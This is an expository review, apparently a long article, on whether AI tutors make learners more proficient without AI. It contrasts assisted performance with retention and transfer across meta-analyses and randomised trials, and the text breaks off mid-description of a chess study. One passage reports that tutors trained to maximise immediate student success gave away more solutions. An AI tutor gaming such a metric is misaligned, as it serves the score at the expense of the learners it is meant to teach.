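# Do AI tutors make people more proficient? Evaluation with real learners and with simulated users

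## Doing a task with AI and learning to do it

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches a person a subject or skill. Most current ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and teach through conversation by explaining ideas, setting problems, giving hints and commenting on attempts. Evaluating a tutor means finding out whether people can do something after using it that they could not do before. It is easier to check whether their work improved while they were using it, but that improvement may come from the chatbot, because a chatbot that can explain a problem can usually also solve it.

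A student with a page of algebra problems can paste each one into a chatbot and copy down the answer. She can also show it her own attempt, ask why the second line is wrong, and fix the line herself. Either way she hands in a correct page. When she copies the answers, she is using the chatbot as an assistant, whose purpose is to get the task finished. That is enough for an engineer who only needs a formula converted, even if he learns nothing. A tutor is meant to make the student better at algebra, so the page matters only as practice.

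Psychologists made this distinction for computers well before ChatGPT existed. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson separated effects "with" a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from effects "of" a technology, which appear later when the person works without it. In *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, Salomon described the effects "of" a computer as durable "cognitive residues". Both papers argue that the effects depend heavily on how mindfully the person engages with the machine, so the same program can have lasting effects on some users and not others.

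Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the AI is available. Proficiency is what the person can do without AI, as measured by an unassisted test. Learning is a lasting gain in proficiency. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from later unassisted tests.

Such tests measure retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as maintaining knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years, and transfer as being able to apply them wherever they are relevant, not only in situations that match the training. A student who can solve quadratic equations on Friday but has forgotten the method by the end of the month has a retention problem. If she can solve them only when they look like the ones she practised, she has a transfer problem.

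### Why practice scores can mislead

The distinction between doing well in practice and lasting learning comes from experiments without AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of this work. It defines "performance" as what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it, and "learning" as the relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Assisted performance is performance in this sense, because the AI is a condition of practice that can raise the score while it is present.

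Their review shows that either learning or visible improvement can occur without the other. The classic case of learning without visible improvement is a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, who put three groups of rats in a complex maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end and one group never did. The third group found no food until day 11 and found it regularly from then on. Up to day 11, these rats made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Then their errors dropped at once to about the level of the rats that had always found food. They had been learning the maze while wandering through it, but their behaviour didn't show this until there was food at the end.

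Conversely, students can do well in practice but learn little. The clearest example comes from mathematics. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, taught college students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. Some students practised one solid at a time and others worked through the same problems in mixed order. During practice the one-at-a-time group solved 89% of the problems and the mixed group 60%. On a test a week later the one-at-a-time group solved 20% and the mixed group 63%. A likely reason is that a student doing ten problems of one type in a row knows which formula to use before reading the question, whereas the test required students to choose the formula themselves.

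Help from another person can have the same effect, and is perhaps the closest thing in the older literature to help from an AI assistant. In one study that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people practised following a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests, but six weeks later it did worse than the unguided group and no better than people who had only watched.

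Even an unassisted test can rank learning methods wrongly if it comes too soon, and learners' own impressions can be wrong too. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), undergraduates either read a short passage in four study periods or read it in one and wrote down what they remembered in the other three. After five minutes, the rereaders recalled 83% of the passage and the self-testers 71%. Among students tested after a week instead, the rereaders recalled 40% and the self-testers 61%. Yet before the final test, the rereaders had been more confident that they would remember the passage in a week (4.8 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale).

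Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but learning more durable. On this account, people build a skill partly by recalling facts and by noticing and correcting errors, so they learn less when an assistant does these things for them. This worry is reasonable, but it is inferred from experiments on memory and movement. Some difficulties only waste time, and people can learn something from a good example that they would not learn from an hour of struggling alone.

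### Output, skill and the change in skill

A little notation helps to keep the quantities apart. It comes from Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a paper that proposes a way of studying what AI use does to people's abilities. Y stands for the immediate output: the essay, the code or the answer that a person produces, with help if help is available. K stands for unassisted capability, or proficiency. Fan writes K₀ for its level before a period of AI use and K₁ for its level afterwards, and includes retention and transfer in what K should cover. The change is then

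ΔK = K₁ − K₀

An assistant should raise Y, while a tutor should produce a larger ΔK than whatever the learner would otherwise have done with the time, because most people who practise something for an hour improve a little even without a tutor.

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Two groups of students score 40 out of 100 on an unassisted algebra test. One group then practises with a chatbot and the other practises alone. Afterwards, both groups take a comparable test without AI.

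| Group | Practice score (Y) | Test before (K₀) | Test after (K₁) | Change (ΔK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with AI | 90 | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Practised alone | 60 | 40 | 60 | +20 |

In these made-up numbers, learners who practiced with AI score 30 points higher during practice but 10 points lower on the later test. Someone who saw only one of these results would recommend the chatbot or advise against it depending on which one they saw. The same kind of reversal occurred in an experiment in Turkish high schools.

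The starting score, K₀, also matters. In the table, the AI group learned something, but less than the other group. If both groups had started at 55, the same final scores would mean that the AI group had got worse by 5 points. Without measuring K₀, it is easy to report that a group lost skill when it only learned less than the other group, or the reverse.

Fan adds two more letters for what happens between the tests. Z is the condition that researchers or designers set, such as a chatbot that gives full answers or one that gives only hints. A is how the student and the AI actually divide the work of planning, drafting, checking and correcting. Z does not determine A, because one student can click through hints without thinking while another analyzes a finished answer line by line. Researchers can assign Z at random but can only observe A, and none of the trials Fan reviews assigned A at random.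 If students who asked for explanations learned more than students who asked for answers, this may be because explanations teach better or because stronger or keener students ask for them.

### Why usage data cannot settle the matter

AI companies hold enormous records of how people use their systems, but Fan argues that these records cannot show whether AI makes people more proficient. Fan calls this problem the "stock–formation gap". A person is in the "stock" state when their ability in a field is largely formed and they use AI to apply it. They are in the "formation" state while the ability is still developing. The states describe a person's position in a particular field at a particular time, so a senior programmer who picks up an unfamiliar code library is back in formation for that library.

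An experienced accountant and a trainee might type the same request for a spreadsheet that reconciles two ledgers. The accountant could have built it herself, will probably notice if it is wrong, and saves twenty minutes, so most of the effect for her is on Y. The trainee may have skipped the practice that teaches accountants to understand reconciliation, or may study the result and learn from it. Both logs contain a task, a style of interaction and an output, but not K₀ or K₁, so they could be identical.

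The records also lean towards skilled work. Fan's main example is the Anthropic Economic Index, which the maker of the chatbot Claude built from more than four million conversations. Fan combined its figures with the education requirements of 670 US occupations. Average AI exposure was 12 to 13% in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or more, and below 1% in those that require little formal preparation. Across all 670, the rank correlation between exposure and required education was 0.425, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Evidence from such data that AI makes people productive therefore applies mostly to work they already have the skills to do.

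The analysis compares occupations, so it cannot show that the individual users were experts. The data also include many learners, since coursework makes up roughly one in eight conversations on a major assistant platform. The central argument still holds, because the logs contain no test of how anyone, expert or beginner, performs without assistance.

Researchers can measure learning from usage records when a platform has built-in tests. Dedicated tutoring platforms have long logged each step of a student's work and used it to estimate their skills. Fan also cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students there spent less time on problems that AI can do, and their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised retention tests. General-purpose chatbots, where most student use of AI now takes place, have no equivalent tests.

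Linking chat logs to school grades does not automatically solve this problem. Fan tried it with a public dataset of 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap could not be attributed to AI. Fan concludes that there is no proof that AI is eroding skills across the population, and that researchers could not detect it with existing data if it were.

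### Trials, effect sizes and simulated learners

The standard way to isolate the effect of a tutor is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tutor and who does something else. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, measured or not. A difference in their later scores beyond what chance would produce is therefore an effect of the assignment. However, even a flawless trial tests the AI only as an assistant, not as a tutor, if the only outcome it measures is Y.

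In *Coach not crutch*, Lira and colleagues (2025) measured both how well people did a task with AI and how well they learned to do it. They gave 2,238 people a writing test and a short lesson on clear writing, then randomly assigned them to practise rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, practise without it, or not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, and most took another test without AI the next day.

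To compare results across tests with different scales, researchers convert them into effect sizes. The most common effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the algebra example were 20 points, the effect size for the AI group would be 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 in practice and −10 ÷ 20 = −0.5 on the test.

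In the cover-letter trial, people who practised with the AI tool scored 1.01 standard deviations higher during practice than people who practised alone. They were still ahead by 0.38 on an unassisted test straight afterwards, and by 0.41 a day later. If the scores follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.38 puts the average member of the AI group above about 65% of the comparison group. So Y and K can rise together, and here they did even though the AI group put in less effort. But the gain in skill was well under half the gain in output, and a language model did the scoring. When human readers chose between pairs of letters from the unassisted test, the difference was small. They preferred letters by the AI group 54% of the time and letters by those who had practised alone 50% of the time.

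Trials like this take thousands of participants or months in schools, and developers who change a tutor every few weeks want results sooner. Many use simulated learners, which are programs, now usually language models, that play a student in conversation with a tutor. Simulated learners are one kind of simulated user, a program that plays a person using an AI system.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) treats simulating a student's performance and simulating a student's learning as separate goals. To simulate performance, a program has to give the right and wrong answers that a student at a certain level would give at one moment, which can be enough for estimating how hard an exam question is. To simulate learning, it also has to acquire and forget skills as teaching goes on, and respond differently to a hint than to a full solution.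 In Fan's notation, simulating performance requires a believable K at one point in time, while testing a tutor requires a believable ΔK.

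## What studies of AI help usually measure

Most research on AI tutors doesn't test what a student can do alone. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) coded 88 papers on conversational tutors built on language models, most of them published between 2022 and August 2026. Ten of the papers measured learning in real people, and one tested transfer or delayed retention.

### Five levels of evidence

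Adak and colleagues rated each paper on a five-level scale by the strongest claim about learners that its evidence supports. The last column of the table is cumulative, so each paper also counts at every level below its own.

| Level | What the evidence concerns | Papers that stop here | Papers that get at least this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component of the tutor, or single replies | 12 | 88 (100%) |
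| E2 | Pedagogical quality | 49 | 76 (86.4%) |
| E3 | Results on a task, or behaviour in the session | 17 | 27 (30.7%) |
| E4 | Learning gains in real people | 9 | 10 (11.4%) |
| E5 | Transfer or delayed retention | 1 | 1 (1.1%) |

E1 covers papers about parts of a tutor, such as a program that estimates from a conversation which skills a student has mastered. At E2, people or a language model rate how well the tutor teaches, such as whether it noticed the student's mistake and gave guidance the student could act on. The resulting pedagogical quality score can be high even if no student learns anything, and raters can work from stored conversations with no student present.

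E3 papers measure what happens after the tutor replies, such as whether the student goes on to solve the problem. The student may be simulated, as in four of the 17 papers that stop at E3. One of these, EduClaw-Bench, evaluates tutors over repeated sessions with a single simulated learner. Only studies at E4 or above have to measure learning in real people.

An evaluation can reach a high level without showing that the tutor worked. The evaluation of Ruffle&Riley, a conversational tutor, counts as E4. Students who used the tutor were more engaged than students who read a text, but the test detected no additional short-term learning. The one E5 paper, by Oreopoulos and colleagues, tested an AI tutor added to a mathematics platform in US middle schools. It found no statistically significant overall improvement on the delayed test, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed controlled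 studies of AI in education for Stanford University in November 2026.

Adak and colleagues warn that their percentages are "not failure rates", because many of the 88 papers describe a way of modelling students or scoring tutors and never set out to show that anyone learned. A fairer base is the 62 papers whose tutor follows an explicit teaching strategy, of which 10 (16.1%) measured human learning. The same 10 make up 29.4% of the 34 papers that report some outcome for the learner or the task. The levels rank papers by what they claim rather than how well the research was done, so a careful E2 paper can be better research than a sloppy E4 one. The 88 papers also don't include every relevant study. *Coach not crutch*, the cover-letter trial with an unassisted test a day later, is missing.

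The concentration at E2 matters more because pedagogical quality scores may not reliably predict learning. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Cao and colleagues in which 199 US college students practised applying a principle of multimedia design. Some got the correct answer and an explanation at once. Others first got encouragement, prompts and hints, which is closer to what teachers usually recommend, and they reported feeling more encouraged and more independent. But the students who got the answer at once scored higher on the test afterwards. A rater who counts holding back the answer as good teaching would probably have preferred the chatbot whose students scored lower. Answers do not always beat hints, since the hint-giving tutor did better than the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish high-school experiment, but a rating of the dialogue cannot show which approach worked better.

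### Two large averages

Experiments that compare students who use ChatGPT with students who don't should come closer to measuring learning. By 2025 there were enough of them for meta-analysis, which averages effect sizes across many studies. *Does ChatGPT Enhance Student Learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined 62 studies and reported an overall effect of g = 0.70, where g is an effect size with a small correction for small samples. Wang and Fan (2025) combined 51 studies and reported g = 0.87 for what they called "learning performance".

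These are very large effects for education. If scores follow a bell curve, g = 0.70 puts the average ChatGPT user above about 76% of the comparison group, and g = 0.87 above about 81%. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Color Me Confounded* that such figures, taken at face value, would make ChatGPT more effective than intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs built solely to teach.

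The rules for choosing studies help explain the results. Both meta-analyses required one group that used ChatGPT and one that did not, but neither required the groups to take the final test without AI. A study could therefore qualify by showing that students with ChatGPT produced better work than students without it, which is a finding about assisted performance.

The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on April 22, 2026, after its editors found discrepancies that undermined their confidence in the analysis and conclusions. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh writes in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a commentary that the National Education Policy Center republished, that the paper had by then spread widely on social media and collected hundreds of citations. The retraction does not by itself discredit the experiments that the paper summarised. Many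 of them are also in Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis, which has not been retracted.

### What the underlying studies had measured

Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, argue that readers can't interpret an effect unless they know exactly what the ChatGPT group did, what the control group did, and whether the outcome is a valid measure of learning. They checked a subset of the studies in Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis, and only a small minority met all three requirements. They conclude that the meta-analysis's pooled effect could be too high or too low, and that nobody can yet attribute the gains to ChatGPT.

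Lawson and colleagues then checked both meta-analyses in full. Two people coded every article, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They counted each comparison between a ChatGPT group and a control group separately, since an article can contain more than one. They found 63 usable comparisons behind Deng and colleagues' results and 46 behind Wang and Fan's. Wang and Fan's list of 51 experiments included a duplicate, a retracted paper, a study with no control group, another meta-analysis, and two studies in which students never used ChatGPT themselves.

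The first question was how many comparisons measured learning directly, with a test, essay, project or exercise, rather than by asking students how much they thought they had learned.

| How the study measured learning | Deng and colleagues (63 comparisons) | Wang and Fan (46 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without ChatGPT in the final test | 41 (65%) | 28 (61%) |
| Directly, but the ChatGPT group used it in the final test | 7 (11%) | 8 (17%) |
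| Not directly (for example, self-reports or motivation) | 14 (22%) | 10 (22%) |
| Impossible to tell | 1 (2%) | 0 |

One of the comparisons in the second row comes from a study of translation by Moneus and Al-Wasy. In the final test, one group translated a text with ChatGPT and the other translated it without any technology. The study's title refers only to the effect of AI on the quality of translators' performance, and the test is a reasonable way to measure that. A meta-analysis of learning then included the study as evidence about learning.

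More than a third of the comparisons in each meta-analysis therefore provide little or no evidence about unassisted ability. The effect on the headline averages is harder to judge. Both meta-analyses calculated separate averages for outcomes such as motivation, so the headline averages may exclude some of the self-report studies, and Lawson and colleagues did not recalculate g without the assisted tests. The two columns can't be added together because the meta-analyses share 31 articles.

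Assisted tests do not fully explain the positive results. When Lawson and colleagues looked only at comparisons with a direct measure and a final test without ChatGPT, most still favoured ChatGPT.

| Result | Deng and colleagues (41 comparisons) | Wang and Fan (28 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT group did better | 27 (66%) | 18 (64%) |
| Control group did better | 2 (5%) | 1 (4%) |
| No significant difference | 9 (22%) | 6 (21%) |
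| Mixed across measures | 1 (2%) | 2 (7%) |
| Unusable statistics | 2 (5%) | 1 (4%) |

In these wins, the groups often differed in more than whether they used ChatGPT. For example, if one group solves problems with ChatGPT's help and the other gets no help, a difference might show only that help is useful. Lawson and colleagues checked whether both groups had the same kinds of teaching, the same practice with the sort of task on the final test, and the same amount of time. Among the 27 wins in Deng and colleagues' set, the groups were comparable on all three counts in 1 and not comparable in 11, and the articles gave too little information to tell in the other 15. Among the 18 wins in Wang and Fan's set, the groups were comparable in 2, not comparable in 6, and unclear in 10.

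Missing information also limits this criticism. Of the 63 comparisons in Deng and colleagues' set, only 6 pass if Lawson and colleagues count every unclear case as a violation, but 43 pass if they give every unclear case the benefit of the doubt. A school might also reply that it does not care whether the gain came from ChatGPT or from the feedback it delivered, as long as students learn. Lawson and colleagues accept that reasoning if the researchers claim a benefit for the whole package and not for the technology. Researchers can at least easily avoid the mistake of testing one group with ChatGPT and the other without it.

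### The studies that nobody published

Even if every experiment had used a sound test, the average effect could still be too high. Studies that find a clear benefit are more likely to be published than studies that find nothing, and meta-analyses mostly average published results. Statisticians can estimate this publication bias from patterns in those results, such as a shortage of small studies with small effects.

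In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After they corrected for it, the average effect was 0.196 standard deviations, roughly a third of the uncorrected figure. If their model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true average lies between 0.000 and 0.323 (the 95% credible interval).

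Results varied widely around this average. Bartoš and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new study would probably fall, of −1.521 to 1.908. A new study could therefore plausibly find AI users far behind the comparison group or far ahead of it. They looked for kinds of study that showed consistent benefits and found none. Studies from before and after 2023 did not differ substantially, so the arrival of ChatGPT did not obviously change the results.

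Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed Wang and Fan's meta-analysis in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. The evidence for a benefit disappeared once they adjusted for publication bias.

Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises robust Bayesian meta-analysis, a method of correcting for publication bias that Bartoš helped to develop. The method averages over several models, including one in which the true effect is exactly zero, and this can pull the estimate towards zero even when a real effect exists. This is a good reason not to treat a small corrected average as proof that AI does not help. Bartoš and colleagues do not draw that conclusion; in a passage that Williamson quotes, they call a positive effect on learning plausible and say that the existing studies are too weak to establish it.

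Estimates from other meta-analyses vary widely. *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?* (2026) pooled 37 studies and found g = 0.255. Zhang's *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* pooled 52 and found g = 1.193, from outcomes that included grades as well as test scores. Correcting for publication bias would not make such figures comparable, because it adjusts for missing studies but not for differences in what the studies measured, such as an essay written with AI help and a test taken without it.

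### Results with and without access

Stanford's AI Hub for Education used a stricter standard when it reviewed its repository of research relevant to schools twice in 2026. It kept only papers whose design can show cause and effect, which are mostly randomised trials, along with some studies that use natural comparisons.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, the March 2026 review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, covers 20 studies selected from 818 papers. Fourteen of these dealt with students, none of them in US schools. Students did significantly better at mathematics practice, programming projects and writing tasks while they had the AI, but the effects were mixed when researchers tested them without it. According to a related Stanford brief, *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, most of the 20 studies examined short-term task performance rather than lasting knowledge or skill.

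By November the repository had doubled to 1,686 papers, and Walker and colleagues had 52 causal papers, 42 of them about students. Five of the new student papers came from US schools. The update distinguishes between using AI to produce work and using it to understand something. Producing work with AI can leave students worse off when they later work alone. Using it for explanation, practice or feedback looks more promising, although several trials found that these uses were no better than ordinary materials. This contrast comes largely from comparing separate trials, which also differed in their tools, tasks and students, so it does not prove that the kind of use caused the difference.

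Two of the new trials show why the final test matters. Gardella and colleagues had 22 programmers at a US university complete tasks with either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or a human partner. Copilot improved their performance and reduced their workload, but having used it did not improve their performance when they repeated the tasks alone about a week later. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. In a study by Lu and colleagues, teaching assistants used AI suggestions when commenting on students' work. The students who received these comments wrote better revisions but did not score significantly higher on a later test, so measuring only the revisions would have suggested that the comments improved learning.

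Students' opinions can mislead in the same way. In a German trial of 50 student teachers, those who analysed physics data with a chatbot enjoyed it more and thought it more effective than those who used Excel, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

Studies that include follow-up tests tend to give them early. Walker and colleagues found US trials in which gains were still present three days to a week later. These trials offer some evidence of retention, which is more than most of the literature offers. Walker and colleagues conclude that the research does not yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term gains.

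### Evaluations that score the pair

Some evaluations deliberately measure assisted performance, meaning what a person and an AI system achieve together. Researchers built them because standard AI benchmarks test a model by itself and can miss failures that appear only when a person is involved, such as when the user asks a vague question or ignores a correct answer.

Collaborative Gym (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) gives a person and an AI agent a shared workspace and a task, such as planning a trip, analysing tables of data or writing the related-work section of a research paper. Either can act or send a message without waiting for a turn. The evaluation covers whether they finish, how good the result is and how they worked together, including who took the initiative and whether the user was satisfied. When real users compared finished results with those of an agent working alone,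 they preferred the collaborative version 86% of the time for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work.

ChatBench, by Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), uses 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. It compares the accuracy of two language models working alone, people working alone, and people answering after a conversation with one of the models. The dataset contains more than 7,000 conversations. A model's accuracy when working alone was a poor guide to the accuracy of people using it, so developers have to test a chatbot with users to learn how useful it is.

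Both projects measure Y, as defined in the previous section. ChatBench also records how people answer without AI and uses those answers as a baseline for the assisted ones. To find out whether people learned from the conversations, the researchers would have had to test them afterwards on new questions without the chatbot. Neither project claims to measure learning, and a high score on either is no reason to expect that people learned.

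### Why output is the usual measure

The simplest reason studies measure output rather than retention is that an essay or a program exists as soon as the session ends, whereas a retention test requires the same people to come back a week or a month later, and some of them won't. Output is also easy to score. Software can check code, and a language model can grade thousands of essays or tutor replies overnight. Adak and colleagues note that tutoring benchmarks concentrate on mathematics because its errors and correct solutions are easy to define.

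The pace of AI development adds to the pressure. The Stanford brief warns that a tool may have changed by the time findings about it are published. Academics also want to publish early. Weidlich and colleagues call the result "fast science".

Commercial demand has the same effect. A company that buys a coding assistant wants working software sooner, and a vendor can demonstrate that in an afternoon. When the vendor adapts the same model for students, it already has measures of finished tasks, time saved and user satisfaction. A school looking at those figures may not notice that they measure what an employer wants rather than what students learn.

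The choice of measure can also change how the tutor behaves. Developers often train a model to raise whatever score they have, and the fastest way to raise the share of problems that students solve is to tell them more of the answer. Adak and colleagues cite an experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, using simulated students, in which the tutor gave away more solutions when training put more weight on immediate success.

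### When assisted performance is the right measure

Assisted performance is still the outcome that matters when the tool will always be there and nobody needs the person to acquire the skill. The teaching assistants in Lu and colleagues' study gave nearly twice as much feedback with AI suggestions, of higher quality and in no more time. Whether they would write better comments after losing the AI matters only if the university is also trying to train them as teachers. In an earlier trial in England, teachers who used AI spent less time preparing lessons, with no detectable loss in the quality of their plans. A final test without the tool would do little to help a head teacher decide whether to buy it.

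A test taken without AI can understate how much a useful tool helps. A translator who will work with AI for the rest of her career may do best to stop practising what it does well and spend the time on judging tone, checking terminology and dealing with clients. Her score on a test of translating without AI might fall while she becomes better at her job.

This argument assumes that the tool will be available and that the person's own skill adds nothing to the joint result. The first assumption is false for a student in a supervised exam. The second is doubtful because someone has to notice when the AI is wrong, which often takes knowledge that people using AI are tempted not to learn. In a small Canadian trial that Walker and colleagues describe, beginners who had ChatGPT write complete programs did well on the task but showed little understanding of the code. They might manage until the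 code fails in a way that ChatGPT cannot fix. Scoring only the finished program would not distinguish them from programmers who could repair it.

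## Experiments that take the AI away before the test

To test whether a beginner understands the program that ChatGPT wrote for her, researchers can take ChatGPT away and ask her to explain or repair some code. To learn whether ChatGPT helped or hindered her, they also need to know how she would have done after practising without it.

In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign learners to practise with or without AI. Both groups work on the same material, and the researchers score the work. Everyone then takes the same test without AI, under the same rules. The practice scores show how AI affects output, and the difference between the groups' test scores shows how practising with it affected proficiency. Some researchers also test everyone before the practice.

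### A chatbot and a hint-giving tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. *PNAS* published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The experiment took place in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. The school places students in classes at random, except in honours classes, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions.

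Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students practised on a set of problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

Only the practice period differed between conditions. Control classes used the textbook and their notes. The "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window running GPT-4, which received the current problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. In the "GPT Tutor" classes, GPT-4 also received the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both supplied by teachers, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer.

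| Group | Practice score | Relative to control | Exam score | Relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4% | | 32.1% | |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | +48% | 26.7% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | +127% | 31.7% | −1% (not significant) |

The scores for the two AI groups are the control average plus the estimated effect. The GPT Base group scored an estimated 5.4 points out of 100 lower than the control group, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

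Students who had more than doubled their practice scores with the hint-giving tutor, GPT Tutor, scored about the same on the exam as the control group, which had only a textbook and notes. GPT Tutor avoided the harm that the plain chatbot, GPT Base, did to exam scores, but it is unlikely to have had a large benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from about −0.11 to +0.08 standard deviations. Students with GPT Tutor still believed that they had done better on the exam, and those with GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse.

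These figures are intention-to-treat effects, which means the researchers counted every class according to its assignment. In five class sessions, students did not get the planned tool, for example because the laptops arrived late. Excluding those sessions did not change the findings.

The plain chatbot may have done harm by teaching students mistakes, or students may have used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. GPT-4 was poor at maths by current standards. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" Its errors lowered practice scores a lot. But the harm to exam scores was not detectably larger on problems where GPT-4 had tended to reason wrongly, so Bastani and colleagues favour the crutch explanation.

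The crutch explanation is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the headline result. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss on problems that GPT-4 always got right was 3.5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the right answers and withheld them, and the trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so repeating the experiment today would test the crutch explanation more cleanly.

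### Programmers learning something new

The same can happen to working adults. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers, most of them junior, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that run several tasks at once. Everyone built two small features with Trio. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could read their code and produce the correct solution on request. The developers knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

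On the quiz, which everyone took without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. Anthropic's own summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), describes the AI group's score as 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations. With 52 people, that estimate is rough, and the true effect could be small or very large.

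Developers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. The time saved was small partly because several of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Developers without AI ran into more errors, including errors involving the concepts in the quiz, and had to resolve them alone. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging. The researchers suspect that the group without AI learned to debug by fixing their own errors, but they did not test this separately.

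A larger study of programming students found no such loss. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Bassner et al., 2026) compared 275 students at the Technical University of Munich who worked on a programming exercise with Iris (a tutor that gives hints and withholds full solutions), unrestricted ChatGPT, or ordinary web resources and no AI. Both AI groups scored significantly higher on the exercise, but the three groups did not differ significantly in conceptual knowledge or in how well they could read code.

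The test results don't support the claim in the university's summary that the smooth progress students make with unrestricted ChatGPT hides "less learning". With roughly 90 students per group, however, the study could easily have missed a difference in learning of less than about 0.4 standard deviations, and the loss in the Turkish exam was half that size. Students with AI also reported less frustration, and those with the hint-giving tutor reported more interest in the work itself, which might help over a whole course.

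### Giving up sooner

People who lose access to an AI may also stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first two, participants worked through fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three problems. The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college-entrance test.

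Everyone could skip a problem at any time. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
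| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The way the first experiment excluded participants was flawed. To analyse only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with GPT-5 could reach three by copying. As a result, 97% of the AI group stayed in the analysis but only 74% of the control group did, and losing its weakest members raised the control group's average. The second experiment used a pretest without AI to decide whom to drop, which removed about 12% of each group. The effect on problems solved fell from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.20, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

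The second experiment gives the better evidence on fractions, and it shows a real but modest drop in unassisted performance after about ten minutes with an AI. The evidence on persistence is weaker. Among the soundly designed experiments, the reading experiment shows the clearest difference in skipping, but it had only 168 participants and counted any answer within five seconds as a skip. Unlike students in an exam, the participants also had no reason to care about the last three problems.

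### Help at the press of a button

AI help can reduce practice over weeks as well as minutes. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a randomised experiment in which members of chess clubs trained at home for 12 weeks on a purpose-built platform. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that the sample was 216 people, all with at least a year of training and about half of them aged 18 or younger. Everyone received automatic AI tips at key moments in their games. One group could also press a button for more help whenever they liked, including being shown the best next move.

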